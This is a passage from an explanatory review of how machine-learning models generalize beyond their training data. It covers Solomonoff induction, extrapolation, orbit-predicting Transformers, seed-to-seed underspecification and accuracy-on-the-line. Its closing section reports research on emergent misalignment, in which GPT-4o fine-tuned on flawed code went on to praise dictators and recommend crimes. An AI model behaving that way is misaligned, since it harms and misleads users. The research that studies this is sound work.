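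The length n still depends on the programming language. The usual reply is that predictions based on different languages converge as data accumulate. Solomonoff prediction is also impossible to compute, and the usual reply to that is to use a computable approximation. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that the two replies are incompatible because computable approximations do not always converge. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, also denies that any prior is universal and questions whether the method justifies Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler explanations are preferable.

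Ebtekar and colleagues accept that there is no absolute simplicity. They replace it with accessibility from an *information vantage point*, which is everything a learner can already look up or run. A program counts as short if it is short given those resources, so a one-line command is a short description of *Hamlet* for someone who can download the text. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better than Solomonoff induction from this vantage point only if its code contains additional information about the data, and that no short program can be expected to create such information from nothing.

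This gives a reason to prefer f(x) = x in Ebtekar and colleagues' example with the three points 4, 8 and 11. A learner could easily have written a program that settles on f(x) = x after the first point. A program that picked the rival cubic before seeing all three points would need to contain equivalent information already. This is a better reason than simplicity as such, but it depends on what the learner starts with, so a learner with different resources could reasonably prefer another function. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions may be wrong and claim only that no realistic alternative would do much better.

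The method also cannot be computed, and its connection to real networks is uncertain. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that a disproportionate share of a wide network's weight space corresponds to functions that narrow networks can compute, but they leave open whether wide networks favour all short programs in the same way. They also cite Pakman and colleagues as evidence that random search generalises well, although gradient descent did better in every comparison in that study.

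The guarantee is also weak for the first inputs outside the seen domain. In the earlier example, the even binary numbers fit both "copy every digit" and "copy the first nine digits and write 0". Suppose the copying program is 10 bits shorter. Both programs predict every even number perfectly, so their weights stay at 1,024 to 1 however many even numbers arrive. On the first odd number, the method therefore gives copying odds of 1,024 to 1. If the right answer ends in 0, the method loses about 10 bits, which the guarantee allows because it limits only the total loss. In a language with a built-in instruction for clearing the last digit, the odds could be reversed.

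## Continuing a curve and explaining an orbit

In the example of the odd binary number, changing the programming language could reverse which of two extensions was more likely. Changing a neural network's *input features*, the numbers that describe each example, can have the same effect.

### A sine wave and its polynomial double

Between −π and π, the degree-9 Taylor polynomial of the sine function, x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880, stays within 0.007 of the sine. Outside that interval, the two diverge quickly. The sine is 0 at both 2π and 3π, but the polynomial is about 12 at 2π and about 796 at 3π.

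Aguilar and colleagues trained several models on noiseless values of sin x from this interval and tested them between π and 3π. One was an ordinary network with five hidden layers of tanh units. Another was *TabPFN*, a pretrained Transformer that takes the training examples as part of its input and predicts new outputs without changing its weights. A third, *SINDy*, fits a sum of a few terms chosen from a list, here powers of x.

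The table gives the average error as a percentage of the average size of the correct answer, so a model that always predicted 0 would score 100. The last column gives the error the same predictions would have if the polynomial were the true function.

| Model | Inputs | Error inside (%) | Error outside, against sine (%) | Error outside, against polynomial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | x | 0.3 | 155.9 | 100.6 |
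| Network | sin x, cos x | 0.3 | 0.3 | 99.8 |
| TabPFN | x | 0.2 | 226.2 | 101.0 |
| TabPFN | sin x, cos x | 0.1 | 0.1 | 99.8 |
| SINDy | x | 0.0 | over 9,999 | 42.5 |

The two networks have the same architecture and the same error inside the interval. Outside the interval, the network that receives only x levels off because its tanh units do. Its predictions there are worse than a constant 0. A ReLU network would continue in straight lines. SINDy continues as a polynomial, so outside the interval it is far closer to the Taylor polynomial than to the sine its data came from.

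The sine and cosine inputs work because they repeat every 2π. The test input 4, for example, has the same sine and cosine as 4 − 2π, or about −2.28, which is inside the training interval. Every test point therefore matches a point in the training interval, so the model only has to interpolate. But these inputs also force the model's function to repeat every 2π, which would be wrong if the data came from the polynomial.

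Pretraining can similarly bias a model toward one way of continuing a curve. *TimesFM*, a pretrained forecasting model, continued the sine with an error of 8.9 per cent when it received only the past values. When those values came from the Taylor polynomial, it still predicted a wave, with an error of 9.5 per cent against the sine and 99.8 per cent against the polynomial.

Other features help only with the right kind of model. Aguilar and colleagues also compared x² with 4^(x − 1), which are equal at 1 and 2 and close in between, but equal 100 and 262,144 at x = 10. Taking logarithms of both the input and the output turns x² into a straight line. With these logarithms, a linear fit to noisy data between 1 and 2 had an error of 3.2 per cent between 2 and 10, while TabPFN had an error of 85.4 per cent. Unlike the sine and cosine, logarithms leave the test inputs outside the training range,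 and TabPFN does not continue trends beyond the values it is given.

### Measurements just past the boundary

Telling two such functions apart can take a great many noisy measurements from the training interval. The limit from the first section implies that no method can guarantee choosing the right one with a probability above Φ(√n·ε/2σ), where n is the number of measurements, σ is the noise and ε is the typical gap between the candidates.

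For n = 100, ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the number in brackets is 10 × 0.01/0.2 = 0.5, and the limit is 69 per cent. The typical gap between the sine and its Taylor polynomial is smaller, about 0.0015. With the same noise, the limit for 100 measurements is 53 per cent, and it takes about 4,700 measurements to raise it to 69 per cent.

A few measurements from just outside the interval work much better. At x = 4, less than one unit past π, the gap has grown to 0.095. Aguilar and colleagues prove that the standard statistical test on m measurements at such a point is correct with probability Φ(√m·gap/2σ). With σ = 0.1 and 16 measurements at x = 4, the test is correct 97 per cent of the time. They also show that if the gap grows by at least r per unit of distance, the typical gap in a strip of width √3·ε/r beyond the boundary is at least ε.

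This suggests a way to choose features. An engineer holds back some data from just outside the training interval, trains one model with each candidate set of features, and keeps the model with the lowest error on the held-back data. In 300 trials on the sine function, this procedure chose sine and cosine every time. Cross-validation, which uses only data from inside the interval, chose them in 81 per cent of the trials and a polynomial in the rest. The noise in these trials was too small for the limit above to matter, so cross-validation made mistakes even though the data contained enough information to avoid them. The procedure requires data from outside the interval, which engineers cannot always collect.

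### Planets further from their stars

One of Aguilar and colleagues' tests on real data uses Kepler's third law, which relates the time T that a planet takes to orbit its star to the size a of its orbit and the mass M of the star. In logarithms the law is a straight line:

log T = 1.5·log a − 0.5·log M + constant.

The training data were 1,881 planets from NASA's Exoplanet Archive that orbit their stars at less than half the distance between the Earth and the Sun, and the test data were 481 planets that orbit further out. A network that predicted a planet's orbital period from the orbit's semi-major axis, a, and the star's mass, M, had an error of 6.9 per cent on the inner planets and 79.0 per cent on the outer ones. A linear fit to the logarithms had an error of 4.2 per cent on the inner planets and 3.8 per cent on the outer ones, and its coefficients, 1.493 for a and −0.493 for M, were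 very close to the 1.5 and −0.5 of Kepler's third law. A network given the same logarithms still had an error of 60.9 per cent on the outer planets.

Aguilar and colleagues stress that the right features are not enough. The model must also be able to express the pattern in terms of those features, and the training data must cover them. In a periodic test problem with d inputs, this took about 4^d examples, or 65,536 for eight inputs.

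Features that are only partly right can mislead. With sines and cosines whose frequency was 10 per cent too low, the error was 0.004 inside the training range and 0.258 outside it. With the exact features, the error was 0.008 both inside and outside. In another test, where four inputs interacted, supplying the exact features for only some of the inputs gave worse results than supplying none.

### The inductive bias probe

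Kepler described how planets move, and Newton later explained the motion with a law of force. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a Transformer that predicts orbits has also learned something like Newton's law.

They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values so that the Transformer could treat positions as *tokens*, the units from which a language model builds text. The Transformer had 109 million weights. After training, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in planets' positions in new systems. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

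A good score on positions does not show how the model predicts them. Vafa and colleagues therefore developed the *inductive bias probe*, which tests how a pretrained model generalizes from a few examples of a new task. The probe requires a hypothesis about which facts about an input matter, and these facts are called the input's *state*. For an orbit under Newton's laws, the state consists of the masses, the relative position and the relative velocity.

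The simplest case is a walker on a line of five positions. The input is a list of moves, and the state is the position where the walker ends up. From position 1, the lists "right" and "right, right, left" both lead to position 2. For a model trained to predict the next move, the probe works as follows:

1. Assign each of the five positions a label of 0 or 1 at random, and give 100 lists of moves the labels of the positions where they end.
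2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on these examples, which means continuing its training on them.
3. Record the copy's predictions for a fixed collection of other lists.
4. Repeat the process with new random labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of lists across all the copies.

If the model has a bias towards the state, each copy should make the same prediction for two lists that end at the same position. Lists that end at different positions should often get different predictions. Vafa and colleagues score each property on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. The Transformer's top prediction for the next move was always legal, but the model scored only 0.48 for treating lists with the same end position alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

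For orbits, the labels in each of the 100 small datasets were numbers given by a different linear function of the state. The researchers compared the fine-tuned copies with an "oracle", a simple model given the true state. The Transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and its predictions often differed between orbits whose states were very similar.

Results for the board game Othello suggest that such a model may instead learn only the distinctions it needs to predict what comes next. A Transformer trained on lists of moves chose a legal next move 99.9 per cent of the time, but its copies tended to confuse different boards, especially boards that allow the same legal moves. A model can predict legal moves without distinguishing these boards.

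A low score on the probe does not mean pretraining was useless. When the new task was to identify which colour had more pieces on the board, the pretrained Transformer was 96 per cent accurate, compared with 75 per cent for one that started from random weights.

### Forces from a model that predicts orbits

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the orbit model to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m1·m2/r², where m1 and m2 are the masses of the planet and its star and r is the distance between them. They first used the planets of our solar system and supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points. The predictions at the other points were poor.

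In a larger experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model to predict the size of the force in 9,000 simulated systems and tested it on 1,000 others. They made the test fairly easy by including two labelled points from each test system in the training data and testing only at points that resembled the training examples. They then used *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers, on five samples of the model's predictions. The search returned a different formula for each sample, and none was Newton's law. One was cos(cos(2.19·m1)), which does not depend on distance.

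When the researchers replaced the Transformer with a simple method that looked up the two labelled examples with the most similar true states, the search found Newton's law in all five samples. The examples therefore contained enough information for a learner with the right bias to recover the law.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the Transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. But all five formulas describe the predictions of the same fine-tuned network. The formulas may differ because no short formula fits those predictions and each search returned a different poor approximation.

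The researchers also gave three language models from 2025 a planet's positions at 450 times and the force on it at 10 of those times, then asked for the missing values. Most of the answers were poor. The prompt did not say that the values were forces, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

### Two explanations from 2026

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the way the orbit model received its positions. Each of the 7,000 possible values of a coordinate started with its own random vector, so the vectors for neighbouring values were no more alike than those for distant ones. The model only partly learned during training which values were close together. The best linear formula for recovering a coordinate from its vector explained 86 per cent of the coordinate's variation. A model that does not represent positions accurately cannot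 accurately compute distances, on which the force depends.

Liu and colleagues trained new Transformers on simulated orbits, with the coordinates given as ordinary numbers. They added noise to the past positions during training so that the models learned to cope with their own small errors. What these models learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With only the last two, a linear formula applied to the model's internal activations could explain 99.9 per cent of the variation in the force. With 100 positions, this fell to about 90 per cent, but the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse became almost perfectly recoverable.

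Two positions are enough for Newton's method because, for a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration,

and the law of gravity gives the acceleration at the current position. A model that receives 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

This result depends on the central mass being the same in all of Liu and colleagues' simulations. In Vafa and colleagues' simulations, the star's mass varied by a factor of ten, and it cannot be inferred from two positions. A model limited to two positions could not have predicted those orbits accurately, whatever law it had learned.

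In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the fine-tuning itself damaged what the orbit model had learned. They repeated the experiment, but left the pretrained weights unchanged and fitted only a linear formula from the model's activations to the force. On 50 test sets with physical parameters outside the pretraining range, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. A linear formula fitted to the raw inputs reached 0.45, so pretraining had made the force easier to recover.

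Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning the model on data in which the star's mass was always the same weakened its representation of speed and distance. This could explain the poor force predictions in the solar-system experiment, where all the planets orbit the same sun. It does not explain the larger experiment by Vafa and colleagues, where the predicted forces were wrong even though the stars' masses varied.

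The two groups also measure different things. A linear formula may recover the force from a model's activations even if the model does not use it to make predictions. Vafa and colleagues measure how the model extends a new task after fine-tuning, which matters to anyone who plans to fine-tune it. But Internò and colleagues show that fine-tuning can make a model look better than it is. In a supernova simulation that the pretrained models predicted badly, a linear formula recovered almost nothing about the internal energy, with a correlation of about 0.2. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably because the model learned the task from the fine-tuning data.

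### When good prediction is enough

A model trained to predict positions may not need a law of force. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) points out that Kepler could predict the planets' positions to within a small fraction of a degree long before Newton explained their motion. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the models that fitted ellipses predicted positions more accurately than those that represented the force, because a fit to many positions is less sensitive to noise.

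The objection is sound if the model is used only to predict more orbits of the same kind, but the law of force matters when conditions change. A spacecraft leaves its ellipse when it fires its engine, as does a comet when it passes close to Jupiter. Someone who knows the law can add the new force and recalculate the path, which a record of past ellipses gives no way to do. Liu and colleagues speculate that models that represent the force would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

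A wider training set can sometimes replace a general law. *Learning the Right Abstraction* (2026) describes models that predict how a vehicle moves over simulated ground. A model trained only on rigid ground had an error of 3.8 per cent of the distance travelled when tested on rigid ground, and 194 per cent on a second type of terrain. A model trained on both had errors of 3.7 and 5.4 per cent. This solution requires knowing in advance which conditions the vehicle will meet and having data from all of them.

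### Systems with more than one regime

However long a recording is, it may contain examples of only one regime. Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* using the Duffing oscillator, which can behave like a ball rolling with friction in a landscape with two valleys. The ball's state, meaning its position and speed, determines which valley it will come to rest in. The states that lead to a valley form its *basin*, and a ball that starts in one basin never enters the other.

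Göring and colleagues prove that, for a system with two basins of attraction, infinitely many smooth laws of motion match the system exactly in the basin that supplied the training data but are wrong by at least a fixed amount elsewhere. They also prove that a learner can avoid this if it builds the law from a fixed list of terms that includes the right ones. Any single trajectory, with certain exceptions, then determines the law in both basins.

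The experiments agree with both theorems. The Duffing oscillator's law contains a cubic term. SINDy recovered both valleys from data on only one when its list of candidate terms included cubic terms, and failed when the list left them out. Three widely used methods without such a list learned the first valley well but not the second, and more data from the first valley did not help.

The way networks are trained adds to the problem. Göring and colleagues took recurrent networks that already reproduced both basins and continued to train them on data from only one. The error in the other basin rose about 20-fold, while the error in the training basin stayed roughly the same. They also found that networks with typical random starting weights almost always describe a system with a single resting point. This is the bias towards simple functions from the previous section, but here the true system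 has more than one resting point.

A system can also enter a new regime when one of its parameters changes. The Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere, settles into a steady state when its parameter ρ is small and becomes chaotic when ρ exceeds about 24.74. In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) trained networks only on values of ρ for which the system settles, then used the networks to predict its behaviour at higher values.

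Ordinary networks let a change in ρ affect every part of the learned law. The training data barely constrain most of these effects, which grow as ρ moves further from the training range. In the true equations, ρ appears in only one place. Trede and colleagues therefore penalised networks in which ρ affected many parts of the law. Networks with and without the penalty did about equally well within the training range, but only the penalised ones correctly predicted the change to chaos and the behaviour well beyond it.

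The penalty helps because it matches how the Lorenz system works. Trede and colleagues acknowledge that in other systems a parameter may affect many parts of the law or enter the equations in a more complicated way than they assume. For networks that advance in fixed time steps, they also derive a limit on how far beyond the training range the predictions are reliable. A parameter's effect over a time step includes a term involving the square of the parameter. These networks leave that term out, so the error grows with distance from the training range even if the network has learned everything else correctly.

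## Models that tie on the test set and differ in use

Trede and colleagues trained their networks in two ways, which is why the networks diverged outside the training range. Networks can also diverge when only the random seed differs between training runs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) documents such differences in image recognition, medicine and language processing.

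In the 2022 journal version, D'Amour and colleagues define a *pipeline* as the full procedure for training and validating a model. A pipeline is *underspecified* if it can return many distinct models that do equally well on held-out data. An in-distribution test cannot distinguish these models, so arbitrary details such as the random seed determine which one the engineer gets.

D'Amour and colleagues compared such models using *stress tests*, which examine a model's outputs on inputs designed to probe a particular requirement. A stress test may compare results across subgroups, such as patients with different skin types, or use data from a new source, such as another camera. It may also change one detail of an input and check whether the output responds as it should.

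Some failures under stress come from a misleading correlation in the training data rather than from underspecification. One classifier of skin lesions relied on surgical ink because doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous. Ink predicts cancer in such data, so any model with the best possible in-distribution score would use it, and retraining with a new seed would not remove the fault. In an underspecified pipeline, a model without the fault could score just as well, but the pipeline does not select for it. Large differences between seeds are a sign of underspecification.

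### Early data from an epidemic

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the idea with a standard epidemic model that divides people into susceptible, infected and recovered. An infected person infects β others per day while everyone else is still susceptible, and stays infected for D days on average. The number of infected people initially grows at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not β and D separately, just as the single example in the first section determined only w1 + 2·w2.

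The table gives three pairs with the same early growth of about 10 per cent a day. The last two columns follow from the model's equations.

| β | D (days) | β − 1/D | Infected at the peak (%) | Ever infected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 31 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.1 | 15 | 80 |
| 0.15 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 94 |

A health ministry that fitted this model in the first weeks could predict a peak 20 times too high or too low, depending on where the fitting procedure started. A separate measurement of how long infections last would show which fit is right, while more counts from the same weeks would hardly help.

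### Image classifiers that differ only in seed

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. On ordinary test images the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images they averaged about 20 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. The copies' accuracy differed much less under other distortions, such as changes in brightness.

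Another stress test, ObjectNet, shows familiar objects in unusual positions and surroundings. The copies were almost equally accurate on it, but two copies gave different answers on about half the images, compared with about a quarter of ordinary test images from the same categories. Models with equal scores on a stress test can therefore also behave differently. The researchers repeated the tests on 30 larger networks that shared one pretrained starting point. These were more accurate and differed less on pixelated images, but differed more on images with reduced contrast.

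D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. The networks scored about the same on photographs from camera types in the training data, but their scores varied more on a camera type that was left out. The researchers also trained fifteen networks, using five seeds for each of three designs, to predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. They then altered the times of day in the records and removed all but a basic set of blood tests, because hospitals differ in what they measure and when. Networks with similar scores on the unaltered records responded differently to these changes, so the choice of seed could affect which patients received a warning.

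When a test set is small, some of the spread in error rate between runs comes from the particular items in it, and the rest comes from real differences between the trained models. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) separates the two for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Across 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller version, the error rate on one test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated standard deviation on an unlimited supply of similar items was only 0.21. For the larger version, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the spread reflected real differences between the models.

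### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same sentence pairs to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Every run began from the same pretrained weights, and only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer differed. On new pairs from the same collection, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On pairs from outside the collection, their scores varied much more than the choice of test items could explain.

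A model can do well on that collection partly by checking whether the words of the second sentence also occur in the first. McCoy and colleagues tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that includes cases where such shortcuts fail. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" contains every word of "the lawyer visited the doctor" but does not imply it. The table gives the copies' accuracy on five constructions of this kind, where guessing would score 50%.

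| What separates word overlap from meaning | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object change places | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| A prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| A relative clause | 9 | 67 | 33 |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12 | 72 | 45 |
| A passive verb | 0 | 4 | 1 |

On the first four constructions, some copies almost always applied the word-overlap rule, while others often used the sentence structure. Since only a small part of the starting weights varied, McCoy and colleagues expected repeating BERT's pretraining to increase the differences. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that copies that used syntax and copies that used word overlap occupy separate regions of weight space, with higher loss between them. Further training with small steps would therefore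 not easily turn one kind into the other.

### Seed differences in more recent models

These studies are old, and BERT is far smaller than today's leading models. Language models still differ little between seeds on in-distribution measures. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the loss of a language model with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of about 0.008 across training runs that varied both the starting weights and the data order.

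Models with the same average loss can still differ on particular kinds of token. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. During training, the models' predictions first became more similar, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again, although the smaller models never completed this last phase. Predictions converged later and less reliably for rare tokens and content words, such as nouns, than for common tokens and function words.

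Yang and Park (2026) ran the largest recent experiment on seeds and behaviour outside the training distribution, reported in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They pretrained 278 small Transformers that differed only in their starting weights and data order. The training text described relations, such as distances, among 5,175 cities identified only by code names. The Transformers never received the cities' coordinates, so they had to infer a map from the relations. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each Transformer to give the angle between two lines connecting cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test combined cities from both groups.

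The pretraining losses were all within 5 per cent of one another. Median accuracy was 89 per cent on new examples of the fine-tuning kind. On the mixed groups, accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 per cent, and only 15 of the 278 Transformers reached 30 per cent. The tenth of the runs with the lowest loss contained two of those 15, about as many as a random tenth would, so choosing by loss would not have found them. Yang and Park also fine-tuned seven pretrained Transformers with 14 seeds each, and found that the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed, except in borderline cases.

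They traced the difference to the map each Transformer formed. When they trained two poor Transformers to match the internal activations of a good one, accuracy on the mixed groups rose to 28 and 27 per cent. Training them to match the good one's outputs instead left accuracy near 7 per cent, even though it brought their outputs on the pretraining text closer to the good one's. Models with the same pretraining behaviour can therefore have internal representations that generalise differently later.

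Copying activations also worked in versions of Pythia, a family of public language models, with 160 million and 410 million weights. In the smaller version, accuracy on unfamiliar questions that require two linked facts rose from 25.6 to 40.3 per cent. Both models are small, and such comparisons are rare for large ones because repeated training is expensive, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out. Seed differences also complicate comparisons of training methods. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran one fine-tuning recipe with new seeds and found that the variation between runs was about twice the sampling variation that error bars usually show.

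### When test accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) reported more encouraging results in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression to Transformers, and compared each one's in-distribution accuracy with its accuracy on data from a different source. On many pairs of datasets, the results fell almost exactly on a straight line. Across 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the line explained 99.7 per cent of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected version. For satellite photographs taken at least three years after the training images, the corresponding line explained 98.4 per cent.

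The line appears after a *probit* transformation, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a normal distribution that has that share of the distribution below it. The line generally runs below the diagonal, which means that models are less accurate on the new data, but they mostly keep their ranking. Changing the amount of training data or the length of training moved a model along the line but not off it. An engineer can therefore aim for better accuracy on such data by improving the ordinary test score.

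This result is compatible with the results on seeds. A line fitted to models of widely varying quality predicts the same accuracy elsewhere for all models that tie on the in-distribution test, so it cannot help anyone choose among them. If their actual accuracies elsewhere differ, the models lie above and below the line. Miller and colleagues found an extreme case in Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting tumours. Among models with 95 per cent accuracy on images from the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50 per cent, which is the same as guessing, to 95 per cent.

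Checking whether accuracy follows a line normally requires the right answers for the new data. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to check without them, by measuring how often pairs of networks gave the same answer on familiar data and on new data. Where accuracy followed a line, agreement did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept.

On foggy versions of CIFAR-10 images, for example, the agreement line has slope 0.870 and intercept −0.239. A network with 95 per cent in-distribution accuracy has a probit value of 1.645, so its predicted probit value on foggy images is 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239, or about 1.19, which corresponds to an accuracy of 88.3 per cent. The true accuracy line, with slope 0.834 and intercept −0.228, gives 87.4 per cent. Where agreement closely followed a line, the method's average error was at most 2 points. On Camelyon17, neither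 accuracy nor agreement followed a line closely, so an engineer could have seen from the scatter in agreement that the method was unreliable there before anyone labelled an image from the new hospital.

### Where the line breaks or reverses

The line does not have to slope upward. Suppose cows mostly appear on grass in the training photographs and mostly on sand in the new ones. A model that relies more on the background will do better on the training photographs and worse on the new ones.

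Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such reversals in Camelyon17. They took ten networks pretrained with different seeds, retrained only the last layer of each, and measured accuracy after every pass through the data. Within nearly every network, accuracy at the new hospital fell as accuracy at the training hospitals rose. The trade-off was clearer when they trained 24 last layers jointly and penalized them for relying on the same features, which produced a wider range of models.

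Earlier researchers could easily have missed this. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the results after the tenth pass and combined all ten networks, the falling pattern disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar in-distribution accuracy and very different accuracy at the new hospital. They also found reversals of varying strength in four of five other datasets. On such data, an engineer who keeps the version with the best ordinary test score will discard the versions that work best elsewhere.

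Noise in the training labels can also make the line slope downward. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes networks trained on handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the label. When some labels were wrong and training continued until the networks fitted every one, networks with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower accuracy on digits whose colour was less informative. The line sloped upward as usual when the labels were correct, or when training stopped before the networks had fitted the wrong ones.

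Two later papers question how much the many upward lines prove. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) attributes them to the choice of test data, in which the misleading patterns are often as helpful as they were in training. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which the upward line does not hold. Such a search could find some of these examples by chance, so the size and coherence of the groups matter more than their existence. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75 per cent of patients at another, although their average performance there was high.

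Forecasts of accuracy based on agreement between models have a similar weakness. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods that predict performance on new data without labels. The methods failed when subgroups in the data carried strong misleading correlations. On image categories without such correlations, agreement between models was a good guide to how they ranked by accuracy.

### Disagreement between reruns, and shared errors

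If two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. So if they disagree on a share δ of the inputs, their average error rate is at least δ/2. Calculating this minimum doesn't require knowing the right answers, and the inputs on which the models disagree are good candidates for a person to check. Disagreement also shows where the data and the training procedure together did not determine the answer.

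Models' actual error can be far above the minimum implied by their disagreements. On the ordinary test, pairs of McCoy and colleagues' BERT copies disagreed on an average of 6.9 per cent of examples. At least one copy is wrong wherever two disagree, so the average error had to be at least about 3.5 per cent, but it was actually about 16 per cent. All 100 copies were wrong on the same 526 of the 9,815 examples, though a few of those had questionable labels. If each copy had erred independently on 16 per cent of the examples, the chance of all 100 being wrong on even one example would have been practically zero.

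Baek and colleagues cite a result that disagreement between seeds does track the error itself on in-distribution data if the models are *calibrated* as a group. This means, for instance, that answers with 80 per cent of the group's support are right 80 per cent of the time. But checking calibration on new data requires the right answers, which the engineer lacks.

Reruns share the training data, the architecture and the training rule, so they also share most of the inductive bias. On HANS, retraining exposed the uncertainty about prepositional phrases, where accuracy ranged from 4 to 76 per cent. On passives, the copies nearly always agreed on the wrong answer, so retraining revealed almost nothing about the problem, and someone had to think of testing passives to find it.

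The missing row of the parity table is an even clearer case. Ma and colleagues' ordinary Transformers got it wrong with every seed. Since only two answers are possible, they all agreed, so forecasting accuracy from agreement would have given 100 per cent for that row.

Comparing models with different biases can sometimes reveal differences that rerunning the same training does not. The fully connected and convolutional networks that learned to copy even binary numbers did equally well on even numbers but usually disagreed on odd ones. Language models from different developers are a weaker check, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on a set of standard tests, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. More accurate pairs did so more often.

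The overlap was even greater on questions about Colombian law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

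## Language models fine-tuned on narrow data

In Yang and Park's experiment, the map that a small Transformer formed during pretraining affected how it generalized on a later task. Large language models learn far more before fine-tuning. They first learn to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, and developers then train them to answer as a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller dataset, usually to change how the model handles one kind of task.

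Suppose a language model is fine-tuned on thousands of medical questions, each paired with a harmful answer. One function that fits this data, which researchers call the *narrow* solution, gives bad medical advice and answers everything else as before. Another, the *general* solution, behaves badly on every subject. Both give harmful answers to new medical questions, so telling them apart requires questions about other subjects, such as money or marriage.

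### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user had not asked for. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with human values, such as deceiving or harming people.

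*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on 48 preregistered questions. The lower figure is the better guide to how common the behaviour was.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, and *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that training on insecure code the user had requested for teaching did not either. The flawed programs were the same with and without the teaching request, so the code alone cannot explain the result. A programmer who hands over flawed code without warning is careless or malicious, while one who writes it for a security course is being helpful. The request and the answer together are evidence about what kind of assistant is answering, and the fine-tuned model's behaviour changed accordingly.

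Other researchers have since produced emergent misalignment with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports.

### Training a model to be bad only at medicine

In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) try to explain why fine-tuning leads to the general solution. They note that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment, and take this as a sign that researchers poorly understand the inductive biases of language models.

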